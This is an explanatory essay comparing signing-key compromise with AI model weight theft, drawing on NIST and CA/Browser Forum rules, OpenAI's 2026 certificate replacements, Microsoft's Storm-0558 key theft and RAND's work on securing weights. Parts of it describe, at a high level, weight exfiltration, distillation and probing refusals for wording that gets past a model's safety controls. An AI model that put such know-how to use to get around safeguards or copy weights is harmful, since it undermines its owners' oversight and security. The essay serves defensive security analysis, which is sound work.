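# Whether brief access to model weights or signing keys amounts to full compromise

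## What signing keys and model weights are, and what access to them means

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to digitally sign software, certificates and messages. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. Owners sometimes learn that an intruder or an unsupervised employee had access to one of these secrets for a few minutes or hours, and they must decide whether to treat it as lost. A false alarm is expensive, because replacing a signing key means reaching everyone who relies on it, and retraining a large model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Missing a real theft can be worse, because the thief can go on using the secret unnoticed.

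### Keys, signatures, certificates and login tokens

In public-key cryptography, the owner generates two mathematically related numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and hands out the other (the public key). *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes working out the private key from the public one as computationally infeasible, which is why the owner can publish the public key safely. To sign a file, the owner's software reduces it to a short digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the file is unaltered and that the signature came from the matching private key.

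That check shows the recipient which key made the signature, but not who owns the key. A certificate identifies the owner. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the same guidance, describes how certificates are issued and used. A person or company generates a key pair and proves its identity to a registration authority, for instance with a passport. A certification authority then puts the public key and the owner's name into a certificate and signs it with its own private key. When signed data arrives, the recipient obtains the certificate, verifies the authority's signature on it, and uses the public key inside it to verify the signature on the data. The whole process depends on the authority's private key, because anyone who controls it can issue certificates in any name.

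Signed login tokens use the same mechanism. An identity service checks an employee's password once, then issues and signs a small file that records who the employee is and when the login expires. The employee presents this token to a mail server or file store, which verifies the signature and opens the account without seeing the password. Anyone with the service's signing key can therefore create a token for any user without knowing a password.

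Barker calls those who depend on a key the relying parties. A software publisher's relying parties are all the computers that install its updates, a certification authority's are everyone who accepts its certificates, and an identity service's are all the systems that accept its tokens. None of them can distinguish a signature the owner intended from one an intruder made with the same key, because verification gives the same result for both.

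### Model weights

A large language model consists of a fairly small program and an enormous table of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The finished numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the program is useless without them. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), the computer converts the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. It then repeats this for each token that follows.

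RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focuses its study of theft prevention on model weights because they hold the product of everything that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model without restrictions or monitoring. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might infer from them.

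Computing power has also become less of an obstacle to using stolen weights. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes running Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters with published weights, on a single Apple computer with 128 GB of memory by reading whatever does not fit from disk. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a similar setup for a model of about 750 billion parameters on a 24 GB laptop. These setups are slow (Kimi K3 took 1.87 seconds per token at best), and a thief would need far more hardware to serve many users, but a single personal computer can be enough for private use.

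Copies of a model's weights exist in several places at once. Files in storage hold the finished model and earlier versions of it. During training, a cluster of machines keeps the current version in memory and saves it at intervals. Afterwards, the owner loads copies onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations other organisations run on their own premises. Each environment has its own staff and software with potential access to a copy.

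The owner can keep the weights encrypted in storage and on the network, so that someone who steals a disk can't use them without the decryption key. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, because the chips multiply by the actual numbers. On the Apple machine, each token of Kimi K3 requires reading 24 GiB from a pool of 1.446 TB, plus a smaller block of weights that every token needs. Data centres hold all the weights in fast memory. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, simulated Kimi K3 divided over 32 AI chips, with about 48.75 GB of weights on each.

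An attacker with enough control over an ordinary inference server can therefore read the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with this access. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by shielding data from the rest of the machine while the chips work on it. RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the most capable states). It first includes confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available".

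### Copying, using and changing

An intruder with access may be able to do one or more of three things: copy the secret out of the owner's system, make that system apply the secret for them, or change the secret or something it protects. Barker's definition of a key compromise covers all three, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) lists matching risks to trained models: theft, misuse and manipulation.

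If a software company keeps its signing key in a file on a server, an intruder who reads the file and sends it to their own machine has copied the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and is designed never to release the key. If the company keeps its key in an HSM, the intruder cannot copy the key but can still use it, by submitting a malicious program to the device and receiving a genuine signature on it. Changing the private key would gain the intruder little, because its signatures would then fail every check. The intruder would gain more by changing the list of public keys that customers' machines accept. Once their own public key is on that list, they can sign updates on their own machine without the company's key.

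Copying a model means sending its weight files to a computer outside the company. Using it means getting answers from it without taking the weights, as when an intruder questions an internal version that lacks the public version's filters. Changing it means, for example, replacing the weight files with a version the intruder has trained further to write insecure code for certain customers. Everyone the company then serves from those files gets the intruder's version.

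An intruder's permissions determine which of the three they can do. An administrator with full rights on an ordinary inference server can do all of them, while a stolen customer account allows only use. Storage systems can also grant permission to write files without permission to read them, and someone with only write permission could replace a model but not copy it.

### What full compromise means

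Full compromise means that an intruder can do everything the secret allows, without further access, for as long as the secret stays valid or useful. Someone who got three signatures out of an HSM has not fully compromised the key, because they can't use it to sign anything else. Someone who can query a model only through a foothold on the owner's server has not fully compromised the model either, because the owner can shut them out.

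A signing key stays valid until its certificate expires or its owner revokes it, but model weights have no expiry date, and a copy stays useful until better models supersede it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A complete, readable copy of a key or a set of weights meets the definition of full compromise as soon as the intruder has it somewhere safe. Cases where the intruder only used the secret a few times, altered it, or copied part of it before being cut off are harder to judge. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. The owner needs to establish at what point brief access becomes full compromise, and four properties of the secret affect the answer.

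| | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 bits (32 bytes) for a common type | 3.6 TB for 1.8 trillion half-precision parameters |
| Can hardware use it without releasing it? | Yes: an HSM signs and keeps the key inside | In part: the chips need the actual numbers, though confidential computing can shield them |
| Can the owner replace it? | Yes, though everyone who relies on it must switch to the new key | The owner can train another model, but a stolen copy keeps working |
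| What does one use yield? | One signature, which others may accept for years | One answer, a tiny part of what the model can do |

The 3.6 TB figure comes from Brown and colleagues, who assumed 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each for a model like GPT-4, whose real size OpenAI has not disclosed. That is more than 100 billion times the size of the key. The size of the weights depends heavily on how many bits the owner uses for each parameter. Kimi K3 has more than 1.5 times as many parameters, yet the 32 portions in the simulation by Yuan and colleagues total only about 1.56 TB, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter.

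RAND expects the size of model weights to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas a 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper. But keys are easier to replace than weights. The last row matters most where an intruder could use the secret but not copy it. One answer from a model is seldom worth much, but one signature may be all an intruder wants if it is on a malicious update that thousands of machines will install.

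### Who gets brief access

RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights and finds that attackers have used the vast majority of them against various real systems. Many would also work against a signing key. Some of the most ordinary methods give inherently brief access.

Malicious code in a build job can gain brief access to signing keys. A build job is the automated run that turns source code into a finished program. It often downloads packages that strangers wrote, and it may sign the program at the end. A malicious package runs with the job's permissions, perhaps for a few minutes, and can reach any key that the job can reach.

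Attackers can also gain access through contractors, who need it to do their work and whose security the owner sees less of. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. As described, this was use of the model, and the commentary does not mention anyone copying the weights.

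An administrator alone with a machine doesn't need to break in. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND's scale adds protection against them only at SL3. Brown and colleagues assume an intruder who has to get the weights out over the network, past whatever limits the owner has set, but someone standing next to the server may be able to plug in a drive and copy them.

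A thief who steals a laptop or disk has only brief access to the building but unlimited time with the device. The device's usefulness to the thief depends on whether it holds the secret and whether the secret is readable. A visitor can also do harm without taking the device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of the machine somebody plugs it into.

An owner who discovers any of these often has to act before knowing what the person or program did while they had access. The owner can assume either that any unauthorised access counts as compromise or that the damage depends on what the access allowed.

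## The view that any unauthorised access counts as compromise

Under the stricter view, an owner who learns that an intruder could reach a signing key should replace it without waiting to find out whether the intruder took it. The rules for website certificates and the US government's guidance on keys both tend to support this view.

### The rule for website certificates

The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) state the view most explicitly. They define a private key as compromised "if its value has been disclosed to an unauthorized person", or if such a person "has had access to it". The Forum is a voluntary group of certification authorities and browser makers, and its requirements set out how authorities must issue and revoke the certificates that identify websites.

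After a brief intrusion, the second condition usually decides whether a key counts as compromised. Suppose an intruder spent five minutes on a server with permission to read the key file. On the natural reading, the key is compromised even if nobody can show that the intruder opened the file. If the condition applied only when someone could prove that the intruder had learned the key, it would add nothing to the first condition.

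The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 93*, which passed unanimously in November 2012, contained an earlier, broader definition. It included both conditions and added a third, which counted a key as compromised if there was a "practical technique" by which an unauthorised person might discover it. The definition also covered keys that anyone could easily calculate from the public key, and keys made by a clearly flawed method. The ballot gave the Debian weak key as an example. A bug in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had left so few possible keys that an attacker could try them all.

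Under the 2012 wording, a key could count as compromised before any intruder had access to it. Under the August 2026 wording (version 2.2.9, a review copy that includes an amendment not yet in effect), a key is compromised only if someone has learned it or, as in 2012, had access to it. The other cases are now separate grounds for revoking a certificate, and some of them allow more time.

The definition matters because a certification authority must revoke a customer's certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the customer's key is compromised. Revocation tells everyone who relies on the certificate to stop trusting it. If someone reports a problem, the authority must investigate and send preliminary findings to the customer and the reporter within 24 hours, but the investigation does not extend the revocation deadline.

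| What the authority learns | Deadline for revoking |
|---|---|
| An unauthorised person learned the customer's key or had access to it | 24 hours |
| A proven method can easily compute the key from the public key | 24 hours |
| A proven method exposes the key to compromise, or the method that generated it was flawed | 5 days, preferably 24 hours |
| Someone misused the certificate | 5 days, preferably 24 hours |
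| The compromised key belongs to a subordinate authority, which issues certificates itself | 7 days |
| The certificate is valid for 7 days or less | None |

The rules also forbid certificate authorities to suspend a certificate while its owner investigates, so an authority can only revoke it or leave it in force.

The deadline for revoking a certificate starts only when the certificate authority has evidence, and outsiders can rarely provide evidence of access. In *Policy 2.7.1:MRSP Issue #205*, Wilson (2020), writing for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, proposed that authorities be required to publish which proofs of compromise they accept. Many gave only contact details. In the discussion that followed, Dimitris Zacharopoulos listed what a reporter might submit: the private key itself, a plain message signed with it, or a certificate request.

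Each of these shows that the reporter has the key or can use it, so none would help someone who knows only that an intruder spent ten minutes on the server. That information is usually in the owner's logs, so the strict rule depends on owners coming forward. The CA/Browser Forum makes this easy, because an owner who asks for revocation in writing gets it within 24 hours without having to give a reason.

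### What NIST requires on suspicion

NIST's guidance (Barker, 2020) treats a key as compromised on suspicion, without requiring evidence. Anyone who suspects a compromise is responsible for reporting it. A key in normal use is in the active state, and it moves to the compromised state when its confidentiality "becomes suspect". The owner must then revoke it and stop signing with it.

Under the guidance, a key is generally compromised when an unauthorised party receives it or works it out. This is narrower than the CA/Browser Forum's definition, because access alone is not enough. But a suspected compromise has the same consequences as a proven one, so an owner who follows the guidance after an intrusion will often respond as they would under the Forum's definition.

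An owner who suspects a compromise may suspend the key, which means nobody signs with it, and investigate before starting what Barker calls "costly revocation and replacement processes". If the suspicion proves unfounded, the key goes back into use. Until then, signatures dated during the suspension are invalid, and according to the guidance it may be unwise to verify even older ones. Suspension therefore suits a key that the owner uses a few times a year, but a company that ships software updates every day would have to stop shipping them while it investigated.

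The December 2025 draft revision is stricter about what owners must do when a key is compromised or may have been. The 2020 edition tells them to destroy a compromised private key but sets no deadline. In the draft, Barker says that private signature keys must move "immediately to the destroyed state when a compromise is suspected". The draft still allows an owner who suspects a compromise to suspend the key while investigating, which seems to conflict with the duty to destroy it immediately. The two rules are consistent if that duty begins only once the owner has given up on ruling out a compromise, but the draft does not say this.

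Once the owner destroys their copy of a signing key, they can no longer sign anything with it, even by mistake, so any later signature must be a forgery. A thief's copy still works, but revoking the key gets other people to reject those forgeries.

### The two-person rule

Armed forces apply a stricter standard to their most sensitive keys. Under the two-person rule, which the US military calls two-person integrity, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to the keying material, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other departs from it. Even a fully cleared officer who spends ten minutes alone with a key breaches the rule, whatever they do in that time.

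The two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with the key, extends the strict view to people with authorised access. This is useful because logs are least informative about insiders. When an administrator whose job includes maintaining the key store opens it, the log entry looks the same whether or not they made a copy. Under the rule, an investigator can treat being alone with the key as a breach without having to judge the administrator's honesty. The breach doesn't prove that anyone copied the key, but it leaves the owner without a witness who could confirm that nobody did.

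Certification authorities follow a civilian version of the rule. The CA/Browser Forum requires "dual control" in a physically secured place whenever an authority's staff back up, store or recover its private key.

### Why the owner can't rule out a copy

Copying a key leaves the original file unchanged, and the owner's software goes on signing with it. A log may show that a program opened the file, but many systems don't record every read, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to edit the logs. Records of network traffic are little help, because a 32-byte key could be sent out inside an ordinary web request.

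The owner may later learn from a forged signature that someone stole the key, but no similar discovery could confirm that it is safe. If a thief waits six months before using the key, the owner's records will show no misuse during that time. Barker describes an undetected compromise as the worst kind, and an owner who acts only on evidence of theft has no protection against it.

Replacing a key usually takes little effort by comparison. A computer can generate a new one in moments, and NIST suggests using a private signature key for only one to three years, so an owner who replaces a key after an incident is largely doing planned work early.

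Owners also have an incentive to conclude that a key was not compromised, because they pay to replace it, whereas a forged update would mostly harm the people who install it. A company that investigates itself may therefore settle for weaker evidence than its customers would want. A fixed rule leaves less to the company's judgement. For example, the rules for website certificates require an authority with evidence of compromise to revoke the certificate whether or not its customer agrees.

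### Weighing the probability of theft against the cost of replacement

The argument amounts to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the intruder took a usable copy of the key, L the loss if they did and the owner leaves the key in use, and C the cost of replacing it. If replacement would prevent the loss, the owner should replace the key when

p × L > C.

In a hypothetical case, a software company's investigators put the probability that its signing key was stolen at 2%. A malicious update signed with that key would cost the company and its customers $50 million, and replacing the key would cost $300,000. The expected loss from keeping the key is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. That is more than three times the cost of replacement, so the company should replace the key even though its investigators are 98% sure that nobody took it.

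Dividing C by L gives the probability at which the two costs are equal, here 0.6%. To justify keeping the key, the investigators would have to show that the probability of theft was lower than that, which they can rarely do with so little evidence. For a key like this one, a policy of replacing it after any unauthorised access nearly always leads to the same decision as the calculation, and allows that decision to be made on the first day.

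The example also shows that the owner may have too little incentive to replace the key. If customers would bear 80% of the loss, the company's share would be $10 million, and its expected loss would be 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. Replacing the key would cost $300,000, so a company that counted only its own losses would keep it.

The strict view is weaker for keys that protect little. If the company uses another key only for internal test versions, L might be $1 million. With the same replacement cost, the break-even probability rises to 30%, and replacing the key after every minor incident would usually waste money.

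### OpenAI's two replacements in 2026

OpenAI had to make this decision twice in the spring of 2026. The first case began on 31 March, when attackers compromised Axios, a widely used code library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job in the company's signing process for Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version.

The job had access to the certificate that OpenAI used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the material for notarization, Apple's check on Mac software before distribution. A certificate alone is public and can't sign anything, so OpenAI must mean the certificate together with its private key.

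OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April. It concluded that the certificate was "likely not successfully exfiltrated", based on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. OpenAI did not publish the details, but these reasons suggest that the malicious code may have run when the certificate was not present.

The company treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm and published new versions of its Mac applications, signed with a new certificate. It also reviewed all software notarized under the old certificate, found nothing unexpected, and confirmed that nobody had altered its published applications.

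Those checks could have exposed a thief who had submitted malware to Apple, but not one who had yet to use the key or had signed a program without submitting it. "Likely not" therefore still left some chance of theft, and L is large for a company whose applications run on many people's computers. With the numbers of the illustrative company above, even a 1% chance would have justified replacement.

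OpenAI traced the incident to a mistake in the job's configuration. The job referred to outside code by a label that can move to a newer version, instead of by an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, which would have made it ignore any published too recently for others to have examined them.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) followed on 13 May. Malware from TanStack, another open-source library, had infected two employees' devices. It gained access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could use, and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" from those repositories. They held signing certificates for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows applications, and OpenAI also listed its Android signing keys as affected.

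OpenAI did not say whether the stolen credentials included any signing keys. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates and described replacing them as a precaution. But the case for replacing them was stronger than in April, when OpenAI thought the theft in the Axios case had probably failed. This time it knew that attackers had taken something from the repositories that held the certificates.

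The second incident also shows a limit of replacing keys. After Axios, OpenAI had begun introducing stronger controls, including a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices had not yet received them. The version numbers in its two announcements indicate that the Mac certificate it retired in May was the one it introduced in April. Mac users had to update their applications a second time. A new key is only as safe as the place where the owner keeps it, so an owner who hasn't secured that place may soon incur C again.

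OpenAI did not revoke the old Mac certificate at once in either case. It set a revocation date of 8 May for the first, 38 days after the malicious code ran, and 12 June for the second, 30 days after the announcement. Both times, OpenAI said that revocation could stop Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of genuine applications signed with the old certificate, so users needed time to update.

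In the meantime, OpenAI had arranged to block new notarizations of software signed with the old certificate. A fake application would therefore lack notarization, and macOS would block it unless the user overrode the block. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

OpenAI in effect replaced the key in two steps. Signing new versions with a new key was easy, so it did that early. It waited to revoke the old key, which would have been disruptive at first but less so as more users updated. The block on notarization reduced the damage a thief could do in the meantime. The delay is reasonable on those grounds, though it left users who ignore warnings at some risk.

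The 24-hour deadline described above would have ruled out any such delay, but it did not apply here because the CA/Browser Forum's requirements for website certificates cover only certificates that identify servers on the internet. Apple issues certificates to Mac developers on its own terms. The Forum's separate requirements for code signing could apply to a Windows certificate from a public certification authority, but OpenAI did not name the issuer of its Windows certificates.

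### When replacement breaks working software

OpenAI's delays illustrate the main practical objection to the strict view, that replacing a key can break working software. The problem grows with the number of people who rely on the key. Barker gives the extreme case of a root certification authority's key, on which trust in all the certificates below it depends. If that key is compromised, everyone who uses the system must install a new starting point for trust, typically through expensive physical procedures.

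Even the CA/Browser Forum's rules make some allowance for this. They probably allow seven days to revoke a subordinate authority's certificate because revoking it also disables the certificates that authority has issued to others. Authorities do not always meet their deadlines. Wilson hoped that clearer reporting would reduce the number of incidents filed with Mozilla over late revocations.

A defender of the strict view can answer that the objection concerns only the timing of revocation. The owner can treat the key as compromised from the first day, start using a new one, and revoke the old one once people have had time to switch. This works well if something else protects users in the meantime, as notarization did for OpenAI. If nothing does, a thief can use the old key until it is revoked. Because the strict view doesn't determine when to revoke the key, the owner must then estimate p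 and L to compare the harm of breaking software now with the harm of forged software over the following weeks.

Owners can also make keys easier to replace in advance. Someone who replaces a certificate and its key every week has almost certainly automated the work, so one more replacement takes almost no extra effort. The strict view is easiest to follow for such keys and hardest for a key built into devices that seldom receive updates.

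### Why the rule fails for model weights

Model weights raise a more basic problem, because nobody can rotate them. The rule p × L > C assumes that replacing the secret prevents the loss. This is roughly true for a signing key, since people who learn of the revocation will reject signatures from the stolen key. But a thief can run a stolen model without anyone else accepting it, so training a new one would not prevent the loss, and the incident gives the owner no reason to retrain however large p and L are.

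The label "compromised" also becomes less useful for weights over time. An owner can replace a signing key and start with a clean record, but can't do the same with weights, so a model that counted as compromised once would count as compromised for the rest of its useful life. A large company keeps copies of the weights on so many machines that it can expect repeated incidents of unauthorised access. If every incident counted, the label would eventually cover both stolen models and models that nobody had stolen.

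For example, if any unauthorised access counts as compromise, the reported breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access compromised the model from the day its limited release began. Anthropic could not have learned from that classification whether anyone outside the company could now run the model on their own machines, which was what it most needed to know.

Parts of the strict view also apply to weights. The two-person rule works before an incident and doesn't depend on replacing anything afterwards. An owner who fears the weights have been copied can replace every password and key the intruder might have seen, warn people who could be harmed by misuse of the model, and stop relying on safeguards that work only while the weights are secret.

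But these steps recover much less than revoking a key does, and some of them are costly if the alarm is false. It is often better to replace a signing key than to investigate whether the intruder copied it. Weights have no cheap replacement, so it is worth investigating what the intruder could have done with their access.

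## The view that the damage depends on what the access allowed

Under the second view, the owner should work out what the intruder could have done with their access and respond to that. An intruder who could only request signatures from a hardware security module (HSM) keeps those signatures after the access ends, but does not have the key. Similarly, an intruder who could only send prompts to a model keeps its answers, but does not have the weights.

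An owner who treats both cases as full compromise ignores protection they have already paid for. A company buys an HSM so that a break-in on the server next to it won't expose the key. If the company replaces the key after every such break-in, it gets much less for its money. The CA/Browser Forum's definition of compromise doesn't settle the HSM case, because "access" to a key could mean the ability to read it or only to use it through the device.

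The case is stronger for weights than for signing keys. An owner can't rotate weights, so the right response depends on what the intruder got, and can range from closing one account to warning governments that someone else has a copy. RAND observes that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to all of them, so an owner can let many people use a model while letting very few copy it.

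### Rate times duration

A simple bound expresses the view. Let T be the length of the access, c the fastest rate at which the intruder could have copied data out, and u the fastest rate at which they could have used the secret. Then

amount copied ≤ c × T

number of uses ≤ u × T.

Whatever the intruder changed comes on top, because a change can go on doing damage after the access ends.

An intruder who can send requests to a company's hardware security module for 30 minutes can get at most 36,000 signatures if the device makes no more than 20 a second. If a release manager has to approve each request and takes a minute to do so, the limit falls to 30 signatures. An intruder who spends the same half hour querying a model that produces 100 tokens a second gets at most 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words at RAND's rate of about three words to four tokens.

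These limits count uses and don't measure harm, so the owner must also consider what one use can do.

The limit on uses also fails once c × T reaches the size of the secret, because the intruder then has a copy they can use elsewhere without being limited by u or T. At one kilobyte per second, copying a 32-byte key from an ordinary file takes about a thirtieth of a second. If the intruder could read the key, this view therefore leads to the same decision as the strict one. The two views differ over secrets that hardware prevents the intruder from reading, or that are too large to copy in the time.

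To apply the bound, the owner must know:

- when the access began and ended, including any earlier visit and any password the intruder kept for a later one
- what the intruder's account let them do, and whether they gained further permissions
- the fastest rates of copying and use that the system would have allowed
- what one use could achieve, which for a signature depends on who accepts it
- what the intruder changed
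- whether another copy of the secret lay within reach, for instance in a backup.

Owners can easily overlook the last item. An HSM brings c down to zero only if no copy of the key exists outside it.

### Grading the access of outside evaluators

AI companies already make judgements of this kind when they let outsiders test unreleased models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out a scheme for doing so. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it with Google's support, and the work drew on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025. It divides access into three tiers:

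- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, and gets only basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may be able to train it further on their own data.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator has the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

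Hurel and colleagues then rate eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that it helps meaningfully without being the main mechanism, and a low rating that it contributes only indirectly or a little. These are the ratings for three of the eight kinds:

| Risk | Sending prompts (AL1–AL2) | Reading the model's internals (AL2–AL3) | Changing the model's internals (AL2–AL3) |
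|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
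| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Prompt-only access is rated high only for bypassing safety controls, because someone with it can study which requests the model refuses and look for wording that gets through. They might then spread a method that works, which contributes to the medium rating for real-world harm. Probing also shows them roughly what the model can do, though this helps only a little in building another model. They can't manipulate the model itself, since prompts don't change the weights.

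The other ratings for prompts concern the evaluator's conduct and security. An evaluator might accidentally reveal a weakness in the model's safeguards or share a password carelessly. If the account stays open after the evaluation ends, someone could keep extracting information through it for months.

Theft is rated medium even for an intruder who can only prompt the model and read its answers, because a patient user can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Distillation takes many queries, so the limit u × T is useful here. A few minutes of prompting yields far less training material than a forgotten account does.

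Hurel and colleagues don't explain why access that outlasts its permission is "not applicable" to someone who can read the model's internals. The bound suggests one possible reason. Someone who can read the weights can copy them, and then no longer needs the access.

They also cite the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta sent approved researchers the model with unrestricted access to its underlying files, and the complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had intended the researchers to study the model, but having copies of the files also allowed them to distribute it.

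The ratings are weaker evidence about intruders than about evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the risks are still theoretical. The scheme also covers people a company has chosen to give access, usually under a contract, whereas an intruder will try to get beyond the tier where they started. Hurel and colleagues themselves warn that attackers can use low-risk access as a first step towards something worse.

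How far an intruder gets depends partly on skill. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by resources and capabilities, and estimates how feasible each method of reaching the weights would be for each category. It interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. It showed them draft estimates, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. The final estimates are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

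This grading matters after an incident because some intruders can do more than others with the same stolen login. An amateur with a customer's password will probably only send prompts, while a state's hackers may know a flaw that lets them get from the customer's account to the server behind it. An owner who doesn't know who the intruder was should assume it was the most capable attacker likely to want the secret.

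### How Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key

The bound and both gradings help only an owner who can find out what happened. Microsoft could not do so after a theft discovered in 2023. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

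In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Investigators link the group to China. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

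The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and Microsoft's mail servers accepted them. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. It replaced its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, then stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage that it linked to the manual process. It had no system to alert staff when an active key grew too old.

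Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a consumer key opened a government department's email that it should not have been able to open. In September 2018 the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one shared place, so that a single application could serve both kinds of customer. Applications then had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the key was the right kind for the account, but Microsoft's software library did only the first check automatically.

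When Microsoft's mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed the library did both checks. From then on, a valid consumer signature was enough to open an enterprise mailbox. According to the Board, the stolen key and this flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi", which its security staff had written to find unusual entries in a log of every access to its mail. The log was part of a premium licence the department paid for. The alert went off on 16 June, and the department told Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was signing tokens with the 2016 key. It invalidated the key in late June.

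### How the group got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider stealing the key as Microsoft created it to an attacker breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft announced what it called the most probable explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, producing a crash dump, a file that records what was in a program's memory. A bug had left the key in the file. Staff had moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

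The company soon realised that it had no evidence for an essential part of this explanation, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft still thinks the key most likely left the signing environment through an operational error, and by June 2026 it had added nothing to its account.

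The bound is little use to an owner in a case like this. The theft could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the first forged token in 2023. Microsoft dated the first forgery to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have been earlier, since standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. The group could sign tokens on its own machines, so no limit on Microsoft's signing system slowed it down.

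In Microsoft's view, the group's own caution kept the number of victims low. It seems to have chosen its targets selectively to avoid detection. The Board could not rule out that the group had also taken other keys. It considered the loss of a key through unknown means "far more significant" than a loss the owner can explain, because the thief's route may still be open.

An earlier intrusion shows how an assessment based on permissions could go wrong. From April to August 2021, Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network, using the account of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes the group had infected the engineer's device before the purchase. An assessor at the time would have had good reason to think the signing keys were safe, because company policy required them to stay on the production network. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis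 is right, the intruder could reach a copy in a place where nobody thought to look. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

Following the strict view might not have protected the key in 2021 either, because an owner who replaces every key an intruder could reach must still know which keys those are. Routine replacement doesn't require that knowledge. The Board found that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys.

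### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its mail system within weeks and replaced its other signing keys, but the larger changes took longer. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes moving the keys that sign login tokens for consumer and enterprise accounts into hardware security modules with automatic rotation, a step it had announced in September 2024. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines protected by confidential computing.

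The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, as saying that the company's changes help against the methods "we suspect the actor used". If a company doesn't know how a thief got in, it can only close the routes it suspects.

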